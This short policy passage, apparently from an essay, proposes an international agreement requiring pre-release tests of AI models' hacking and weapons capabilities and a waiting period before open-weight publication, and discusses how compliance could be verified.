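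A limited agreement might be enough to start with. Governments could require the same tests for hacking and weapons abilities before a developer publishes weights, and a waiting period for models that do well on them, so that software makers everywhere could fix the worst flaws first. China would have reason to join, since its banks and hospitals also have vulnerable software. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because any country can download the published weights and repeat the tests. Verifying limits on what companies do with unreleased models would be much harder, and would probably require each country to admit foreign inspectors or trust the other country's inspectors.
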